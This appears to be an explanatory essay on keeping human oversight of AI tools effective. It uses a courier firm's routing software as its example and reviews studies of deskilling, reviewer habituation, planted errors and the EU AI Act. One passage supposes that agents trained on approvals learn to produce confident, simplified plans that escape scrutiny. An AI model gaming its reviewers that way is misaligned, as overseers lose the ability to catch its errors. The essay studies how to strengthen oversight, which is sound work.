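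Several routes may be acceptable for each closure, so the firm should write down what makes a route good before the test begins. It might require that the medicine arrives before the pharmacy shuts, that the van can legally use every road, and that no delivery is more than half an hour late. Two experienced people can then score every route without knowing whether it came from a dispatcher, the software or both. They should also record how much harm each bad route would do, and the firm should record how long each decision took.

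It helps to agree in advance what each result would mean.

| Result | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Dispatchers with the software beat both dispatchers alone and the software alone | Keep the tool and the review |
| They beat dispatchers alone but not the software alone | Limit review to routes where a mistake is serious or dispatchers know something the software doesn't |
| They do worse than dispatchers alone | Stop using the tool until the team has found out why |

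In the middle case, the firm should look at the routes that dispatchers changed before it removes any dispatchers. If most of the harmful changes involve ordinary parcels and most of the useful ones involve medicine, the dispatchers can leave the parcels to the software and concentrate on the medicine. The firm should also repeat the test after a major update, because the new version will make different mistakes, and dispatchers who learned to spot the old mistakes may miss the new ones.

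## Keeping skill and responsibility over long use

A test that lasts a few weeks measures dispatchers who still remember how to plan a route by hand. After two years with good software, they may be out of practice, and colleagues hired in the meantime may never have learned. People will still be responsible for approving the routes, including those the software gets wrong.

### What automation leaves for people

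*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of automated industrial plants lose skill. Engineers automate what they can, then leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. A failing plant is harder to control than one running normally, so taking over requires more skill than usual, but watching gives little practice. Operators' fine timing gets worse, and they find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Many operators in 1983 had once run their plants by hand and could still draw on that experience, but later generations would not have it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

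The argument assumes that people handle the hard cases, which is less true now. In the Air Force's third trial, the best software produced viable plans for unfamiliar problems about twice as often as people did. If routing software is that good, a firm has no reason to give a dispatcher a route just because it is difficult. It still needs the dispatcher to plan routes when the software is down and to supply facts the software lacks, such as that the pharmacist will wait until half past three. Supplying those facts takes knowledge of the town and its customers, which has little to do with skill at ordering twelve stops.

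Better software weakens that part of Bainbridge's argument but strengthens another. A firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem broadly acceptable, and Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task".

Keeping dispatchers in practice can also make some routes worse. Suppose the software finds a good route for 90% of difficult closures, a practised dispatcher for 70% and a rusty one for 50%. If the software is down for 20 of these closures a year, having practised dispatchers means four more good routes. But if they stay in practice by planning 50 live closures a year that the software could have handled, the firm loses ten good routes. It would do better to let them practise on last year's closures, where a bad route delays nobody.

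### Doctors who had got used to AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that the same 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

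In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma (Poland) or one polyp of 5 mm or more (Norway).

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after getting used to it |
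|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. But the clinics had also become much busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Hurried doctors may have searched less carefully, and the study has no record of how long they looked. Examinations with AI also found adenomas less often than examinations had before AI arrived. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if something other than lost skill had affected every examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence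 in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were assigned to that group at random.

The Polish doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so three months probably didn't erase much of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated on days without AI. Such a habit might disappear once the AI is gone for good, which is how Pedersen and colleagues explain the difference between the two studies. However, the Norwegian study can't rule out a lasting loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

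### Finishing a task without learning it

New staff face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Those engineers finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, though that could be chance. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs.

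The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the four engineers who handed over all the work were the fastest and scored 39% on the quiz on average. Seven others, who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, took two and a half minutes longer and scored 65%, almost as much as the people without AI. The engineers chose their own approaches, so the seven may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether anyone was a worse engineer a year later.

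*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed, though this may be partly because people who found the puzzles hard asked more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why evidence spanning years is scarce. Experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned.

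### Seven months of approving agents' code

Reviewing habits can change even if skill does not. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents submitted to public software projects between January and July 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten such submissions. The table compares the earliest tenth of their reviews with the latest tenth.

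| Measure | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, reviewers' approval rate for code by human authors fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so they had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. They favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But people have less to say about code that needs no changes, so better code would produce the same pattern. The code could have improved because the agents received updates during 2025 and reviewers may have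 learned which jobs to give them. Yu and colleagues can't separate these explanations without a measure of the code's quality.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, found no decline in four measures of the comments themselves, including how often they referred to specific code or asked for a specific change. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these were about as specific as before. This is weak evidence that reviewers had not stopped paying attention.

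Each month, the courier firm could have an experienced colleague score a random sample of the routes its dispatchers approved. If dispatchers approve more routes and the share of bad ones stays low, their trust in the tool is probably justified.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. Approving a long stream of mostly sound actions wears down attention, and handing over the work erodes judgement and knowledge. They also fear a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easiest to approve, and agents may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that get even less scrutiny.

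Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. They accept that better explanations and records would help, but point out that a tired person won't read those carefully either. Their case is plausible, but the feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the evidence comes largely from short experiments, older research on automation and people's accounts of their own fatigue.

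The opposing view is that constant supervision wastes effort when a system is reliable. Suppose the dispatcher spends two minutes checking each of 40 routes a day, one route in 200 is bad, and the dispatcher catches half of the bad ones. The dispatcher then spends 80 minutes a day checking and catches one bad route every ten working days, which is more than 13 hours of checking per catch. Preventing a late parcel rarely justifies that much time, though preventing medicine from going missing might. Checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

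The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it. They still disagree about how much a firm should spend on skills it seldom uses. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats keeping people involved as an investment that may preserve the skill a firm needs when the system fails, even though the system outperforms people the rest of the time. That investment makes sense for a hospital that can't send patients home during an outage, but less sense for a courier firm that can deliver most parcels the next day.

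### Practice, planted errors and rotation

Reviewing only serious cases is the remedy that takes the least effort, and the arithmetic above supports it. But somebody has to identify those cases in advance. If the customer record doesn't mention that a parcel holds medicine, nobody will review the route. The firm might find such gaps by checking a few ordinary routes at random.

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that was impractical. The evidence that periodic unaided work preserves skill is mixed. The Polish doctors still performed 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which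 unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, although doctors may have been improving for other reasons.

A theoretical model in *The Institutional Window* (2026) is more pessimistic. It concludes that people need to work on a larger share of cases as AI becomes more reliable, and that radiologists would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from AI. In its basic version, the smallest share that keeps skill steady is:

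*h* = *γ* / (*γ* + *φπ*)

Here *γ* is how fast unused skill fades, *φ* is how fast practice builds it, and *π* is how often the AI is wrong. If *γ* and *φ* are equal and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, *h* is 91%. This figure depends on the assumption that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. The assumption is reasonable for someone who glances at a correct answer and agrees. But a dispatcher who plans a route from scratch gets the same practice whether or not the software would have planned it well. If people learned from every case, *h* would fall to 50% in this example, and it would be lower for someone who forgets more slowly.

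Planting known errors in an agent's output can show whether reviewers still catch faults. Mitchell and colleagues propose doing this and giving people who miss the errors a break, different work or training, but they have not tested it. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. That risk depends on how many errors are planted. If there is one real bad route a week, planting another doubles the error rate, but only from 0.5% to 1%. The firm should tell dispatchers that it plants errors, reveal each one straight after the decision, and make sure that no planted route reaches a driver. This feedback may also help dispatchers, since the programmers who saw how their code had really performed went on to fix more silent defects.

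Even 50 planted errors a year would give only a rough estimate of how often one dispatcher catches them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Pooling results across a team would reduce that risk and give a usable figure sooner.

There is even less evidence for rotation. Yu and colleagues recommend it so that no single reviewer handles too many of an agent's submissions, and suggest a second look at long runs of approvals. Rotation would help if reviewers approve more often out of habit, but if they do so because they have learned what the agent does well, it would waste that knowledge. A firm could have dispatchers alternate between reviewing routes and planning practice routes on the same streets, so that they get a break from approvals and keep learning about the area.

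### Who answers for an approved plan

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

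Knowing that a tool can be wrong and having a button to override it may not prevent much over-reliance by themselves. Skitka told her students that their aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 survey by Ben Green of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate and create a false sense of security.

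That false security may leave the reviewer to take the blame for an error. Suppose a patient goes without medicine because the software used driving times from before the bridge closed. The log records that a dispatcher approved the route at 2.14, but not that the screen hid the age of the driving times, that eleven other routes were waiting, or that the manager had complained about slow approvals. The dispatcher could have rejected the route but had no practical way of knowing that they should. Bainbridge described such work as very boring and very responsible, with no chance to acquire or keep the abilities needed for that responsibility.

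A dispatcher has real control over a fault only if they can get the evidence, have time to examine it, know enough to recognise the problem, and can reject the route without being punished. The firm can check this by planting errors in routes. Suppose its dispatchers catch 45 of 50 planted routes that use closed streets, but only five of 50 with outdated driving times. The firm can then fairly expect them to keep vans out of closed streets. But their approval gives almost no protection against outdated driving times, so the managers who rely on it should be held responsible for the result until they have fixed the display, allowed more time or found another check.
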